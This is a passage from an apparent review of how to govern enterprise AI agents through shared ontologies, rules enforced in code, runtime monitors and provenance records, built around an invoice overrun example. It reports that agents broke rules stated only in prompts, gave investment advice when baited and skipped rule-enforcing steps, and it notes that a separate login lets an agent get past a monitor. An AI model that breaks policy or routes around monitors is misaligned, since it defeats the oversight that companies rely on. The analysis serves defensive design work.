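| Vietnamese banking | .47 | .77 | .76 |
| Vietnamese insurance | .45 | .72 | .74 |
| Average | .58 | .83 | .77 |

The ontology helped most in the Vietnamese industries, where the model presumably had seen the least training data. The questions were in English, so language alone doesn't explain the difference. Tuan and Sanyal use the term "inverse parametric knowledge effect" for this pattern, in which grounding helps most where the model knows least. The ontology lowered scores on some familiar topics. On a question about the levels of a well-known payment-card standard, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.42.

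Part of the effect arises because a low starting score leaves more room to improve. The ontology closed 53% to 55% of the gap to a perfect score in the Vietnamese industries and 28% to 49% in the others, so the pattern remains after this adjustment but is weaker. For Claude, the paragraphs scored higher on average than the ontology, and the difference was not statistically significant on any measure, so the results give no reason to prefer the ontology's structure over prose. Across all three models, the ontology significantly outperformed the paragraphs only once, on how consistently Gemma 4 answered in its assigned role.

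Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge a more basic limit. Their ontology constrains the model's inputs (the context, the available tools and the quality thresholds for those tools) much more than its outputs. An agent can receive a perfect definition of the overrun and still report 28%. They propose a validator to check answers against the ontology, but they had not built it.

Tuan's next results, in *Ontology-Amplified Distillation and Contextuality Auditing for Sovereign Enterprise Language Models* (2026), were mostly negative. Tuan trained a smaller model, which a bank could run on its own hardware, to answer like a larger one that had the ontology. If grounding helps most where a model knows little, the small model should gain more from it than the large one, but Tuan did not test this. On 40 Vietnamese financial tasks, the small model and GPT-5 each succeeded on 36, though the study was too small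 to establish that they were equal.

The scoring was also very lenient. An answer passed if it mentioned at least one of the task's ontology terms, so "The overrun is 28%" would have passed. Both models had those terms in their prompts. Tuan, a co-founder of the company that sells the platform, acknowledges these limits and says nobody should base a purchase on the results.

The same paper examined why agents decide a case differently when the wording or the assigned role changes. Early results suggested a deep inconsistency that the direct effect of the changed prompt could not explain, but it disappeared when Tuan corrected a calculation error. Two explanations remained. Prompts change answers directly, and some yes-or-no questions combined two concepts, such as whether an action is permitted and whether its paperwork is complete. An ontology can fix the second problem by defining each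 term, so that a field called "approved" does not mean "within the limit" to one agent and "signed by a second person" to another.

### Wrong and outdated definitions

An error in a shared definition affects everyone who uses it. If the ontology defines the overrun using the invoice amount after tax, every agent will consistently get the wrong figure of 28%.

Such errors are common when a model builds the ontology. Pan and colleagues' system scored 95.9% with an ontology supplied in advance. When it built its own from the database, documents and examples, its average accuracy was about 69%, rising to 87.5% after it generated practice tasks for itself and corrected the faults it found.

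Tests may miss the error if they come from the same ontology as the faulty definition. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a companion to Tuan and Sanyal's paper, proposes using one ontology as the agent's context, the source of test cases and the grading standard. With the faulty definition, the agent's answer and the test's correct answer would both be 28%, so the agent would pass. Tuan and Sanyal's experiment has this weakness, because its correct answers came from the ontology. A company needs some tests from elsewhere, such as old invoices that experienced staff decided by hand.

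Definitions also go out of date, and so do the queries built on them. In *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, 42 of 48 queries carried over from an earlier set of definitions no longer conformed to the new set. Storing the definition's version with each query lets a company find the queries it has to recheck.

Pan and colleagues' system adopts a correction only if it fixes the reported problem and leaves a set of other answers unchanged. This worked for all 22 corrections they tried. But each correction began with confirmed feedback, so somebody or something had already noticed the error.

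A wrong definition is easier to trace and correct than a model's wrong guess. Once the company finds the error, it can list every decision that used that version of the definition and correct it in one place. If the model chose the column anew for each query, someone has to inspect every query.

### What definitions cost

Ontologies have a reputation for being laborious to build, but models have made the first draft much easier. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *UniDataAgent* that China Unicom, the telecommunications company where most of them work, built an ontology for 27 tables in a few hours instead of about a week. Ganz and Perigaud had a model write the three extra tables without any hand-written code. Muller-Molina's pipeline also needs no hand-modelling.

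Drafting a definition is easier than confirming it. A model can propose that the overrun compares amounts before tax, but someone with authority over the purchasing policy has to confirm this. Duan and colleagues still recommend expert approval for unresolved or high-impact changes. The amount of upkeep also depends on how the definitions are written. According to *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, each executable metric needs its own maintained item, while written descriptions need only one per business area.

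A company can limit the cost by first defining the terms its rules depend on. For the invoice, these are the two tax bases, the order amount, the overrun, the requester and the approver. The company can let the agent query the rest of the database directly in SQL, with a warning that nobody has approved those definitions.

### Whether stronger models still need them

The strongest evidence that agents might not need more than a schema comes from Jacob Matson of the database company MotherDuck. *The 7-Table Fallacy*, by axiussdc, reports that in Matson's tests, leading models answered a public set of 500 questions with 94% to 95% accuracy when given only the schema. Matson concluded that well-named tables give a model everything it needs.

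Descriptive column names are one way to fix what terms mean. If the invoice table had columns called "amount_before_tax" and "amount_after_tax", few current models would confuse them. But names can't easily express that the company measures overruns before tax, or that its fiscal year starts in February.

A stronger model is better at applying a rule it has and at inferring a common one, but it cannot infer a private convention that nobody wrote down. This may be why Rumiantsau and Fokeev found no significant difference between their three models, either with the document or without it. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a sentence of background knowledge raised accuracy by 20 points for GPT-4 but only 5 for a much weaker model. Tuan and Sanyal's finding seems to conflict with this, but the distinction between public and private knowledge reconciles them. Better models will need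 fewer reminders about public standards, such as those for payment cards, but will still need as many about one company's purchasing policy.

Stronger models should also reduce some of the errors that remain after terms are defined. In Pillai's tests, whether a model recognised that a metric had no definition, and whether it decided to ask the user, still depended on the model's ability.

### Accuracy and checkability

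Nearly all of these experiments measured how often the agent was right, but an auditor needs to tell whether a particular answer was right. Accuracy alone doesn't make that possible. If a future model wrote perfect SQL from the raw tables, a reviewer could rerun the exact query but would still need an independent statement of what "overrun" means before calling the answer correct. If an agent gave wrong answers because it used a wrong compiled definition, the reviewer could compare the definition with the policy and say exactly why they were wrong.

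A reviewer can therefore reproduce a result with direct SQL alone. The ontology adds a standard to compare the result with and gives the reviewer less to read. If the agent used the ontology to handle 10,000 invoices, the reviewer can check one definition and then confirm with a program that every run used it. If a model wrote a separate query for each invoice, the reviewer has to establish that all 10,000 queries mean the same thing.

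Relying on another model to check whether queries follow the definitions is risky. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* tested two small models on this task, using explicit definitions. One caught 100 of the 104 faulty cases but also rejected 25 of the 33 good ones. The other rejected only 1 good case but missed 36 faulty ones.

The advantage applies only to figures that pass through the compiler. If the agent can also log in to the database directly, or does the subtraction in its own text, the 28% figure can reach the payment decision with no definition attached.

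## Business constraints: rules written in a prompt and rules enforced in code

An agent that correctly computes the overrun as 6.7% can still pay the invoice, so something has to compare that figure with the 5% limit and stop the payment. A company can leave this to the agent by putting the rule in its prompt. It can also have software check the agent's work afterwards, or check each payment order before it goes through.

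The timing of a check matters most for actions that are hard to undo. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a check must run before a step to prevent a violation, because afterward it can only detect and record it. Timing matters less for text, because software can check a finished answer before anyone reads it.

### The invoice rules as executable checks

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write rules for agents in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. A monitor outside the agent intercepts each action, gathers the relevant facts and works out whether the rules allow it. In this style, the company's limit and approval rule could look like this:

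```
Allow(p)       :- WithinLimit(p), Approved(p).
WithinLimit(p) :- Invoice(p, net), Order(p, order_net), InForce(limit),
                  net <= order_net * (1 + limit).
Approved(p)    :- Amount(p, amount), amount <= 25000.
Approved(p)    :- Approval(p, a), Employee(a), Requester(p, r), a != r.
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and a comma between conditions means "and". The first line allows payment p if it is within the limit and approved. A payment counts as approved if it is for €25,000 or less, or if an employee other than the requester approved it. The limit for the €48,000 invoice is €47,250, so the software cannot derive "WithinLimit" and blocks the payment.

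Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If the approver's name is missing, the software blocks the payment, but a reviewer who finds the same gap six months later cannot tell whether the payment followed the rule. This convention is dangerous if an engineer writes a rule that denies payments instead of one that allows them, such as "deny the payment if the invoice exceeds its ceiling". An invoice with no matching order has no ceiling, so the rule does not deny the payment, and it goes through if the system allows payments by default. Without the condition "Employee(a)", an approval from the shared service account would also count, because that account is not the requester.

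Suppose the agent tries to release the €48,000 invoice after reading version 6 of the policy.

| Where the company put the rule | Result | What the record can contain |
|---|---|---|
| in the prompt | paid | the prompt and the decision, with no separate finding on the rule |
| in a check after payment | paid, then flagged | the payment, both amounts, the limit and the finding "violate" |
| in a check before payment | blocked | the attempt, both amounts, the limit, the finding and the agent's next step |

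Under any of these arrangements, a reviewer can apply the 5% limit later if the company kept the amounts and the dated policies. Only the check before payment can stop a payment that breaks the limit. The company can also log failed attempts at that check, such as the rejected payment missing from the log of the €47,000 invoice.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* requires each rule to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. An auditor can then confirm a decision by rerunning the rule on the logged inputs, which must include the limit in force when the decision was made.

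Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the monitor checks every action before it takes effect. An agent with a separate bank login can bypass the monitor. The facts used in the check must also be accurate. *VeriGuard* (2025) describes a system that formally verifies the code of a policy check, but even verified code can give the wrong result if a model has misread the amount on an invoice.

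### How well prompts work on their own

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) measured how often agents break rules that appear only in a prompt. They used three sets of test tasks, including airline customer service and medical records. In 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the test, agents broke rules that code could have enforced. In one airline case, an agent could cancel a flight that had already departed, although its prompt prohibited helping with such bookings.

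Enforcing the rules in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more. One likely reason is that a blocked agent receives a clear error and can try something permitted, instead of finishing with the wrong result. Code could enforce 74% of the requirements in the three tests, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the values in a tool call.

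Stronger models follow prompts better. In the customer-service tests, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, and current models are much stronger than GPT-5. But a company that pays 10,000 invoices a month would still make ten improper payments a month if its agent broke the rule only 0.1% of the time. There is little reason to accept those errors when four lines of code can enforce the rule.

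The rule is still worth putting in the prompt, because an agent that knows about the limit will waste fewer attempts on payments that the software would block. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" requests and recommends them as guidance, but never as enforcement.

Developers already enforce many rules in code, but often not the most important ones. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined 5,017 constraints on model calls in existing agent systems and found that the surrounding program enforced 78% of them. Of the constraints that applied at the prompt stage, 67% were only requests to the model, including 268 that code could have checked. The code checks more often helped programs recover from bad replies than validated the content. In 18 of 23 systems, the model calls relevant to decisions were no better protected than the rest.

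### A briefing agent with and without enforcement

In *From Prompts to Contracts*, Ahn and Kim (2026) studied how rules are enforced in an agent they built to write investment briefings. The test version covered 25 listed companies in five Korean corporate groups and drew its facts from 113 "source-backed claims", each a short statement tied to a document. For example, one claim is that Samsung Electronics' 2024 revenue was 300.9 trillion won, based on the company's official filing.

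When a user asks a question, code identifies the company, selects the claims that the answer may use and plans its sections. A language model then writes the text. Code checks that the text has the required structure and contains no banned content, such as advice to buy a share or internal record numbers. If the text fails, code uses a template to write the answer from the same claims.

Ahn and Kim put 30 questions to each of three models, three times each, for 270 runs.

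| Check | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| complete trace, no leaks, source links, follow-up questions, no investment advice | 270 on each |
| model's answer valid at the first attempt | 234 |
| expected claims cited | 252 |
| required content visible in the answer | 250 |
| all final checks | 198 |

The choice of model could hardly affect the perfect scores in the first row, because the code itself writes the trace, attaches the links and generates the follow-up questions. The other 72 runs failed at least one check on the part the model wrote. The template took over in only 36 runs, so at least 36 of the failures involved text that had passed the system's own gate, which enforces only the conditions programmed into it, and failed only in the later evaluation.

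A second experiment used one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and varied how the system enforced the rules. It added ten "bait" questions to the original 30. Five asked for a buy-or-sell opinion and a target price, and five asked for internal records. Each setup had 120 runs, three for each question.

| Arrangement | Violations that reached the reader | Ordinary questions refused | Bait questions refused | "Useful" answers |
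|---|---|---|---|---|
| rules in the prompt only | 30 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| external filter | 0 | 4 | 28 | 88 |
| built-in checks and template | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

When the rules were only in the prompt, the model violated them in all 30 bait runs. This is strong evidence that a prompt didn't make this 2025 model follow a rule when the user directly asked for a violation. But the 90 ordinary runs contained no violations, so the experiment doesn't show how often a prompt fails when the user doesn't ask for one.

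The comparison with the external filter is weaker. The filter could pass, edit or refuse an answer but had no template to fall back on, so the experiment mostly measured the value of having a fallback. Of the filter's 32 refusals, 28 were to bait questions, where refusing is arguably a good response. The template's briefing also doesn't tell the user whether to buy the share. The other 4 refusals, in 90 ordinary runs, were a clearer drawback, but that difference was not statistically significant. The usefulness score is also generous, since the prompt-only arrangement got full marks despite its 30 violations.

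A payment agent has no equivalent of the template, because a payment has no harmless substitute. The closest it can come is to hold the invoice and send it to a person with the reason for the hold.

The system logs the model's name, the result of each check and whether it used the template instead of the model's text. By default, it stores only a fingerprint, the length and a short preview of that text. A reviewer can therefore confirm that the code rejected an answer but may not be able to read all of it.

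### Removing what the agent may not use

*From Business Events to Auditable Decisions* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes LOM-action, a system from the Chinese business-software company Yonyou. LOM-action applies business rules by copying the relevant part of a company's knowledge graph and deleting everything the rules exclude. It then makes the decision using only what remains.

Let V be the things in the graph, E the links between them and R the rules that apply. The reduced graph G_R contains

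V_R = {v ∈ V : r(v) is true for every rule r ∈ R}

E_R = {links in E with both ends in V_R}

Suppose the invoice graph contains all three versions of the purchasing policy, and a rule keeps only policies that are in force. The rule removes versions 6 and 8 and their links from the copy of the graph, so the agent can't take a limit from either version. A similar rule could remove the requester from the list of possible approvers. Rules can also add things to the copy, such as a newly created department.

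Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a 42,000-yuan expense claim. The graph of approval routes starts with 17 nodes and 26 links. A rule excludes three nodes that lack a required setting, which leaves 14 nodes and 19 links. Software then finds the shortest route through the reduced graph, from the finance department through a vice-president to the chief financial officer. The log stores the event, the rule, the excluded nodes, the route and the time. The original graph does not change, so an auditor with a snapshot of it can replay each operation and check whether the route is the same.

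In the version that Zhu and colleagues tested, the model reads the rule in the text of the event and issues the deletion calls itself. It can skip them and search the full graph, as the comparison models often did. LOM-action learned the right order of steps from training examples. Enforcement would be very strong if software always did the deleting. Zhu and colleagues plan to have software derive the applicable rules from the ontology, so that the model no longer has to read them in the event text.

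### Whether the right steps are the only valid steps

The tests covered 11 tasks with 100 questions each, on synthetic graphs of 20 to 30 nodes. LOM-action used a 27-billion-parameter model trained on 2,200 examples of these tasks. The two comparison models had no such training.

| Model | Correct answers | Tool-chain F1 | Illusive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOM-action | 93.82% | 98.74% | −0.05 |
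| Doubao-1.8 | 80.00% | 24.42% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.18% | 36.21% | 0.44 |

Tool-chain F1 measures how closely the model's tool calls match an expected sequence. It combines the share of the model's calls that match with the share of expected calls it made. "Illusive accuracy" is accuracy minus F1, so a high value means the model often gave right answers without the expected steps. The published F1 averages don't match the paper's task scores, which average about 10.6% for Doubao and 24.5% for DeepSeek. Using these averages instead would widen the gap between accuracy and F1.

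The index penalises valid sequences of calls that differ from the expected one. A call counts only if its name, arguments and position all match the expected ones. Suppose the expected calls are to find the excluded nodes, delete them and search for a route. An agent that first looks up the graph's size and then makes the same three calls scores zero, because none of them is in the expected position. If it looks up the size at the end instead, it scores 86%, although the decision and the evidence for it are equally good in both cases.

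A low score does not always mean that a model ignored a rule. On four basic tasks that involved no business rule, such as checking whether two nodes are connected, both comparison models were at least 98% accurate but had an F1 of zero. Zhu and colleagues inspected 50 of Doubao's outputs on one of these tasks and found that 47 gave the correct answer without calling a tool. These answers leave no audit trail, but a reviewer with the stored graph can check them quickly.

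The index can also overstate how well a system performs. On a task that involved assigning audit slots without conflicts, LOM-action made every expected call but still got 54% of the answers wrong.

The two tasks with real constraints provide better evidence. LOM-action was right every time about whether a permitted route existed, while the comparison models were right 66% and 64% of the time because they searched the unreduced graph. All three scored between 96% and 98% at finding the shortest permitted route. The shortest route in the full graph was usually permitted anyway, so the comparison models were often right by luck, like the agent that held the invoice because of a draft policy.

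It is unclear how much of this is due to the design. Zhu and colleagues argue that training alone can't explain the F1 gap, but they trained LOM-action on the expected sequences of calls, and an exact-match score favors a model trained this way. They acknowledge that they still need to train the same model without the deletion step and compare the two. It would also help to score the reduced graph, since any sequence of calls that removes the right nodes before the decision follows the rules.

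### What Agentic Redux proves

Checks on individual payments can fail when several agents work at once. Suppose the supplier bills the €45,000 order in two parts of €24,000 net, and a different agent handles each. Each invoice is below the €47,250 ceiling, but the total is €48,000. The Datalog rule above would pass both, because it compares each invoice with the order separately. A better rule adds up all the invoices for an order, but both payments could still pass if the agents run it at the same moment, before either appears in the total.

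Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes the same problem with a $100,000 budget and two agents that can spend $45,000 and $60,000. In Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, agents can only propose changes to the company's records. A central program called the meta-agent, whose checks are ordinary code, deals with one proposal at a time:

1. It computes what the records would look like after the change.
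2. It runs each rule on those records in a fixed order.
3. If every rule passes, it makes the change and logs an approval.
4. If a rule fails, it leaves the records alone, logs which rule failed and why, and either rejects the proposal or sends it to a person.

With a rule on the total, the first €24,000 invoice goes through and the meta-agent stops the second.

Sterling proves that this works using typed lambda calculus, a small formal language for reasoning about programs, which makes it possible to list every kind of step the system can take. The main theorem states that if the records satisfy all the rules at the start, they satisfy them in every state the system can reach. The proof shows that no step can make valid records invalid, because only an approval can change the records, and the meta-agent approves a change only after the resulting records have passed every rule.

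A second theorem covers the log. Each decision adds exactly one entry, nothing else adds entries, and no step alters an old one.

The proofs hold however the agents behave, even if they hallucinate or take orders from an attacker. The proofs do assume that only the meta-agent can change the records and that the running software matches the formal description. Sterling warns that real software has bugs and recommends adding a separate monitor. The records must also be accurate, because the theorem doesn't rule out someone recording a delivery that never arrived.

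When the meta-agent sends a proposal to a human supervisor, the supervisor may approve it even if it breaks a rule, though the log will show the decision. The guarantee then holds only if every human decision also follows the rules.

Each rule must depend only on the current records, and the meta-agent tests every rule after each proposed change. Suppose the rule is "every paid invoice is within the current limit", and the company replaces version 7 of its policy with version 8, which permits only a 3% overrun. The €47,000 invoice that it properly paid last month now breaks the rule. If engineers install the new limit without changing the rule, the records no longer satisfy the theorem's starting condition, and the meta-agent will block every later payment that leaves the old one in the records. The rule must instead use the limit in force when the company paid each invoice, so the records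 must contain the payment dates and the dated policies.

The log also records less about approvals than about refusals. It includes the rule that failed when an action is refused, but only the action, the time and the result when one is approved. To find out why the meta-agent approved the €47,000 invoice, a reviewer has to reconstruct the records as they stood that day and rerun the rules. This is possible if the company kept the starting records and each version of the rules.

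### Perfect enforcement of a bad rule

Sterling's theorem also applies to a bad rule. If someone types 50% instead of 5%, the system will enforce the 50% limit without exception.

In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) tested both how faithfully software enforces a rule and whether the rule itself is good. The experiments used MATRIX, a layer of code that Salas wrote to record the policies, facts and evidence that an agent's work depends on. Other experiments in the paper concern how MATRIX tracks these dependencies.

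One experiment tested whether an agent would stop when it lacked a document it needed. Salas had Phi-4, a small language model, decide cases using a collection of policies. Salas removed a type of source the rules required from two of the cases, so the right response was to send those cases to a person. Phi-4 didn't propose this in any of 12 runs. A simple check for the required source types forced the case to be sent to a person in all 12. In 120 runs with complete sources, the check never intervened by mistake.

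The code clearly did what Salas designed it to do. But the 120 runs repeated only 12 cases. Salas had written those cases along with the rule, and their requirements came after the first results. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the rule would suit anyone else's documents.

A later experiment tried that. Separate AI sessions assembled 30 new packets of documents, and other sessions that had not seen Salas's rule judged whether each packet was complete. They judged 23 incomplete and 7 complete, but the rule blocked all 30, so its 76.7% accuracy was just the share of packets that were incomplete. Salas then tried to repair the rule and tested it on an expanded set of 40 packets, where it admitted only 3 of the 20 complete ones.

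Seven packets is a small sample, and the judges were AI sessions rather than people who do this work. They disagreed about 4 of the 30 packets before a final ruling. Even so, the rule clearly failed because it rejected every acceptable case, and Salas reports it as a failure.

The same thing could easily happen in accounts payable. Suppose a rule requires a document labelled "goods receipt", but one warehouse calls it a "delivery note". The software would hold every invoice for goods from that warehouse. The log would be accurate and complete, and an auditor who checked only whether the software followed its rule would find nothing wrong. To find the fault, the company needs to test the software with invoices that should pass as well as invoices that should fail.

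This matters more as companies start to generate rules automatically. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a pipeline that translates written policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. For their medical-records test, Hong and colleagues had created a policy of 88 rules and written checks by hand for 23 of them. The pipeline covered more than 23 of the rules without hand-coding. But the evaluation focused on how much of the policy the checks enforced and did not measure how well the agent could still do its job, so a set of rules that stopped nearly everything, as Salas's did, could do well.

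Translating a rule can also shift its boundary. The formal version of the "close links" rule, for example, missed a stake of exactly 20%. Testing the 5% limit with invoices for €47,250.00 and €47,250.01 would expose the same kind of error, because only the first should pass.

### Rules that need judgement

Many company policies permit "reasonable" expenses. An engineer could replace "reasonable" with a cap of €60 a head, which code can enforce, but this would change the policy. The cap would block a €312 dinner for four people, or €78 each, even if that is a normal price in the city. It would also allow an employee eating alone to spend €55 on lunch, which may not be reasonable. The cap works better as a trigger that sends more expensive meals to a person for review.

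Some rules seem to need judgement only because the relevant fact is buried in a conversation. For example, a company may want the requester to confirm that the supplier's extra €3,000 was for agreed work. If the requester writes "yes, that's the rush delivery we talked about", code that looks for the word "confirmed" would miss it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) handles such conditions with a second model that reads the whole conversation before any tool call that changes something. This model either passes the call or blocks it and reports what is missing to the agent. Where the company controls the process, it's simpler to have the requester tick a box in the purchasing system, which records the answer in a field that code can check and an auditor can find.

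*From Alignment to Access Control* recommends strict enforcement wherever a policy is definite enough, but accepts probabilistic checks for fuzzy policies, such as a rule against flattering the user. Whether an expense claim is reasonable is also a fuzzy question, and a model is a natural choice for judging it because it can read every receipt. But if few claims are unreasonable, even a good model will block many reasonable ones. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claims are unreasonable and the model judges 95% of both kinds correctly. It will catch 190 of the 200 unreasonable claims but also block 490 reasonable ones, so 72% of the claims it blocks will be reasonable. A company should have a person review blocked claims before it refuses them.

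A model's verdict may also change from one run to the next, which conflicts with the demand that rules be deterministic. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* resolves this by treating the model's judgement as one more step in the agent's run. As with the consultant's fee, a fixed rule can then act on the recorded finding:

```
Allow(e) :- Finding(e, "reasonable", j), MayJudge(j, e),
            Claimant(e, c), j != c.
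```

The rule allows expense e if judge j found it reasonable, had the authority to decide and was not the claimant. Code can't determine whether the dinner was reasonable, but it can block payment until a judge who meets the other two conditions has approved it. The company should also keep the receipts and any explanation the judge saw and, if the judge was a model, the model's version and instructions. An auditor can then assess the expense independently instead of only confirming that a finding exists.

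A manager who approves 200 claims in ten minutes still satisfies this rule. To detect careless approvals, the company can have a second person judge a sample of the claims without seeing the manager's decisions. If the two often disagree, either the manager isn't reading the claims or people interpret "reasonable" differently. In the second case, the company needs to clarify its policy before software can enforce it.

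## Provenance: recording which source, version and step each result depends on

Code that enforces the 5% limit can calculate correctly and still take the limit from a superseded policy. To discover this, a reviewer has to follow the decision back to the policy version, the order and the approval behind it. Provenance is the record of these dependencies. A trace lists the steps in sequence, but the sequence doesn't show which steps a result depended on. For example, an agent may open the draft policy at 10:02 and hold an invoice at 10:03 without using the draft in that decision.

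### Entities, activities and agents

The standard vocabulary for such records is *PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. The model, usually called PROV, has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or an amount. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

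A record of the run that held the €48,000 invoice based on version 7 could look like this in slightly simplified PROV notation. The search also returned the draft, so the prompt contained both documents.

```
entity(policy-v7, [limit="5%"])
entity(draft-v8,  [limit="3%"])
entity(order,     [net="45000"])
entity(invoice,   [net="48000"])
entity(ceiling,   [net="47250"])

used(set-ceiling, policy-v7)
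used(set-ceiling, draft-v8)
used(set-ceiling, order)
wasGeneratedBy(ceiling, set-ceiling)
wasDerivedFrom(ceiling, policy-v7)
wasDerivedFrom(ceiling, order)

used(decide, ceiling)
used(decide, invoice)
wasGeneratedBy(hold, decide)

wasAssociatedWith(decide, payment-agent, instructions-v3)
actedOnBehalfOf(payment-agent, employee)
```

The two activities are "set-ceiling" and "decide". The ceiling derives from version 7 and the order but not from the draft, although the same activity used all three. W3C illustrates the difference between use and derivation with an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. PROV does not specify how to establish a derivation. Here arithmetic is enough to rule out the draft, because it would have produced a different ceiling, €46,350.

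The association line can include a plan, the steps the agent intended to follow. In this graph, the plan is version 3 of the agent's standing instructions. The last line records that the agent acted for an employee, who keeps some responsibility for the outcome, though the line does not specify how much.

A reviewer can follow the graph backwards from the hold to the ceiling and then to version 7. If version 7 contains a mistake, the reviewer can follow the graph forwards to every decision that used it. Li and colleagues base their security audits on the same two traces, backwards to find where a risk entered and forwards to find what it affected.

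PROV can also record the provenance of provenance records. It treats a named set of statements, called a bundle, as an entity, so a company can record who produced the bundle and when. The company could keep the agent's account of a payment in one bundle and the payment system's account in another. If the two disagree, a reviewer can see which software wrote each.

### What agent runs add

PROV predates language models and has no types for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It represents each model call as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, with its settings, and generates a response. It also links each tool execution to the model calls that informed it. An auditor could therefore trace the "set-ceiling" step to the exact prompt containing the two policies and to the model's reply. To record this, a programmer adds a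 one-line marker to the tool's code and wraps the model in a recording program.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on metal 3D printing. For each layer of the part, a simulation scores several ways of controlling the printer, and an agent running on GPT-4o picks one. Each choice influences the next, so one bad choice can affect thousands of layers. They show five kinds of query, including tracing a decision back to the first sensor reading, retrieving the prompt behind a surprising choice and finding every later result that a faulty choice affected.

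This was a preliminary demonstration. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the team used a workflow that mimicked the real one. The demonstration did not measure how often the graph was correct or complete. The first version also recorded only the agent's name and identifier, not the versions of its tools.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing agents and defines nine relations. Three come from PROV unchanged, and four are stricter forms of PROV relations. The other two, "support" and "contradict", are new because they depend on comparing the contents of two records, while PROV covers only how records came about.

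The most useful distinction in the survey is between using a source and depending on it. A step uses every document the software supplies, but it depends on a document only if the step would have run differently without that document.

Wang and colleagues also label each link by its origin. A link is *instrumented* if the software logged it during the run, *inferred* if a person or program worked it out later, and *declared* if the agent asserted it. "Used" links are always instrumented, while "depends on" links are always inferred, usually by changing the source and rerunning the step.

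More detailed logging therefore cannot show what a decision depended on. For an agent that must be audited, Wang and colleagues would limit logging to individual steps and spend the rest of the budget on making runs replayable and on a written procedure for judging whether evidence supports a claim. That seems right for accounts payable, where even a word-by-word log of the model's output would not show which policy the model followed.

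The survey found no benchmark among 25 catalogue entries that tests the whole chain from evidence to action and repair. Measures such as the share of real dependencies a graph captures don't yet have agreed definitions. Vendors' claims of "full provenance" are therefore hard to compare.

### Retrieved, cited, relied on and governing

A record can relate to a decision in four ways, but readers tend to treat the sources listed under an answer as its basis. In the following run, the search returns version 7 and the draft. The agent computes a ceiling of €46,350 from the draft and holds the €48,000 invoice, but cites version 7.

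| Relationship | Records in this run | How a reviewer can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| retrieved | version 7, draft 8 | search log |
| cited | version 7 | the agent's answer |
| relied on | draft 8 | the logged ceiling, or reruns with altered limits |
| governing | version 7 | dated register of adopted policies |

Salas defines good citation using two of these sets. Let G be the records that are in force, authoritative and applicable to the case, and C the records that the agent cites as governing its action. The citations are

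sound if C ⊆ G, and complete if G ⊆ C.

An agent's citations are sound if every record it cites governs the decision, and complete if it cites every record that does. Completeness matters when the decision needs all of its governing records. If the company also requires approvers to hold a written delegation, paying the €47,000 invoice depends on both version 7 and that delegation. Citing only version 7 would be sound but incomplete. If the agent cited version 7, the delegation and the draft, its citations would be complete but unsound, because the draft doesn't govern the payment.

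The run in the table passes both tests because C and G each contain only version 7, but the agent still relied on the draft. Salas's conditions compare citations with the governing records and don't cover what the agent relied on, so a company that checks only citations would miss its use of the draft. The company can reduce this risk by giving the deciding step only the governing records, as Zhu and colleagues' system tries to do by deleting the others first.

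None of the survey's nine relations marks a record as the one in force. €48,000 is above the ceiling in both the draft and version 7, so either would support the hold. Only the company's own register can show which of the two was in force.

### Decision, execution and change provenance

Citations are part of what Salas calls *decision provenance*, which identifies the current authority and accepted facts behind an action and separates them from records the agent only retrieved. *Execution provenance* links each task to evidence of completion that someone other than the agent can check, such as a bank's confirmation of a payment. *Change provenance* records which decisions, tasks and evidence depend on a policy or fact that the company later replaces.

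Salas tested all three with MATRIX, the layer of code described earlier, and the small model Phi-4. (Salas works at Microsoft but did this research independently.)

Study 1 compared three methods of finding and citing policies. Salas wrote five scenarios and 13 company records, including drafts, expired waivers and policies for neighbouring areas. Three scenarios had one governing policy each, and two had none. The model ran each scenario three times under each method, with up to four retrieved records. In the simplest method, the model chose an action and citations directly from the retrieved records. The other two methods added a separate model call to judge which records applied. One made this call every time, and the other made it only when the planning step signalled a need.

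| Method | Expected action | Runs citing a record that didn't govern | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct retrieval | 15 of 15 | 6 | 30 |
| applicability check when signalled | 15 of 15 | 0 | 36 |
| applicability check every time | 15 of 15 | 2 | 41 |

The three methods would have scored equally on a test that checked only actions. All six of direct retrieval's bad citations came from the two scenarios that had no governing policy. One was a harmless change to an internal visual theme, and the other was an unresolved proposal to use biometrics. The model cited irrelevant records in every run of both.

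The study therefore mostly tests whether a model can leave the citation empty. This matters to an auditor because a plausible citation can hide that the company has no policy on the question. But the method with no errors never searched for records in the theme scenario, so it had none to cite wrongly, which accounts for half of its advantage. It also used more model calls. Salas acknowledges that direct retrieval with its own citation checker might close the gap.

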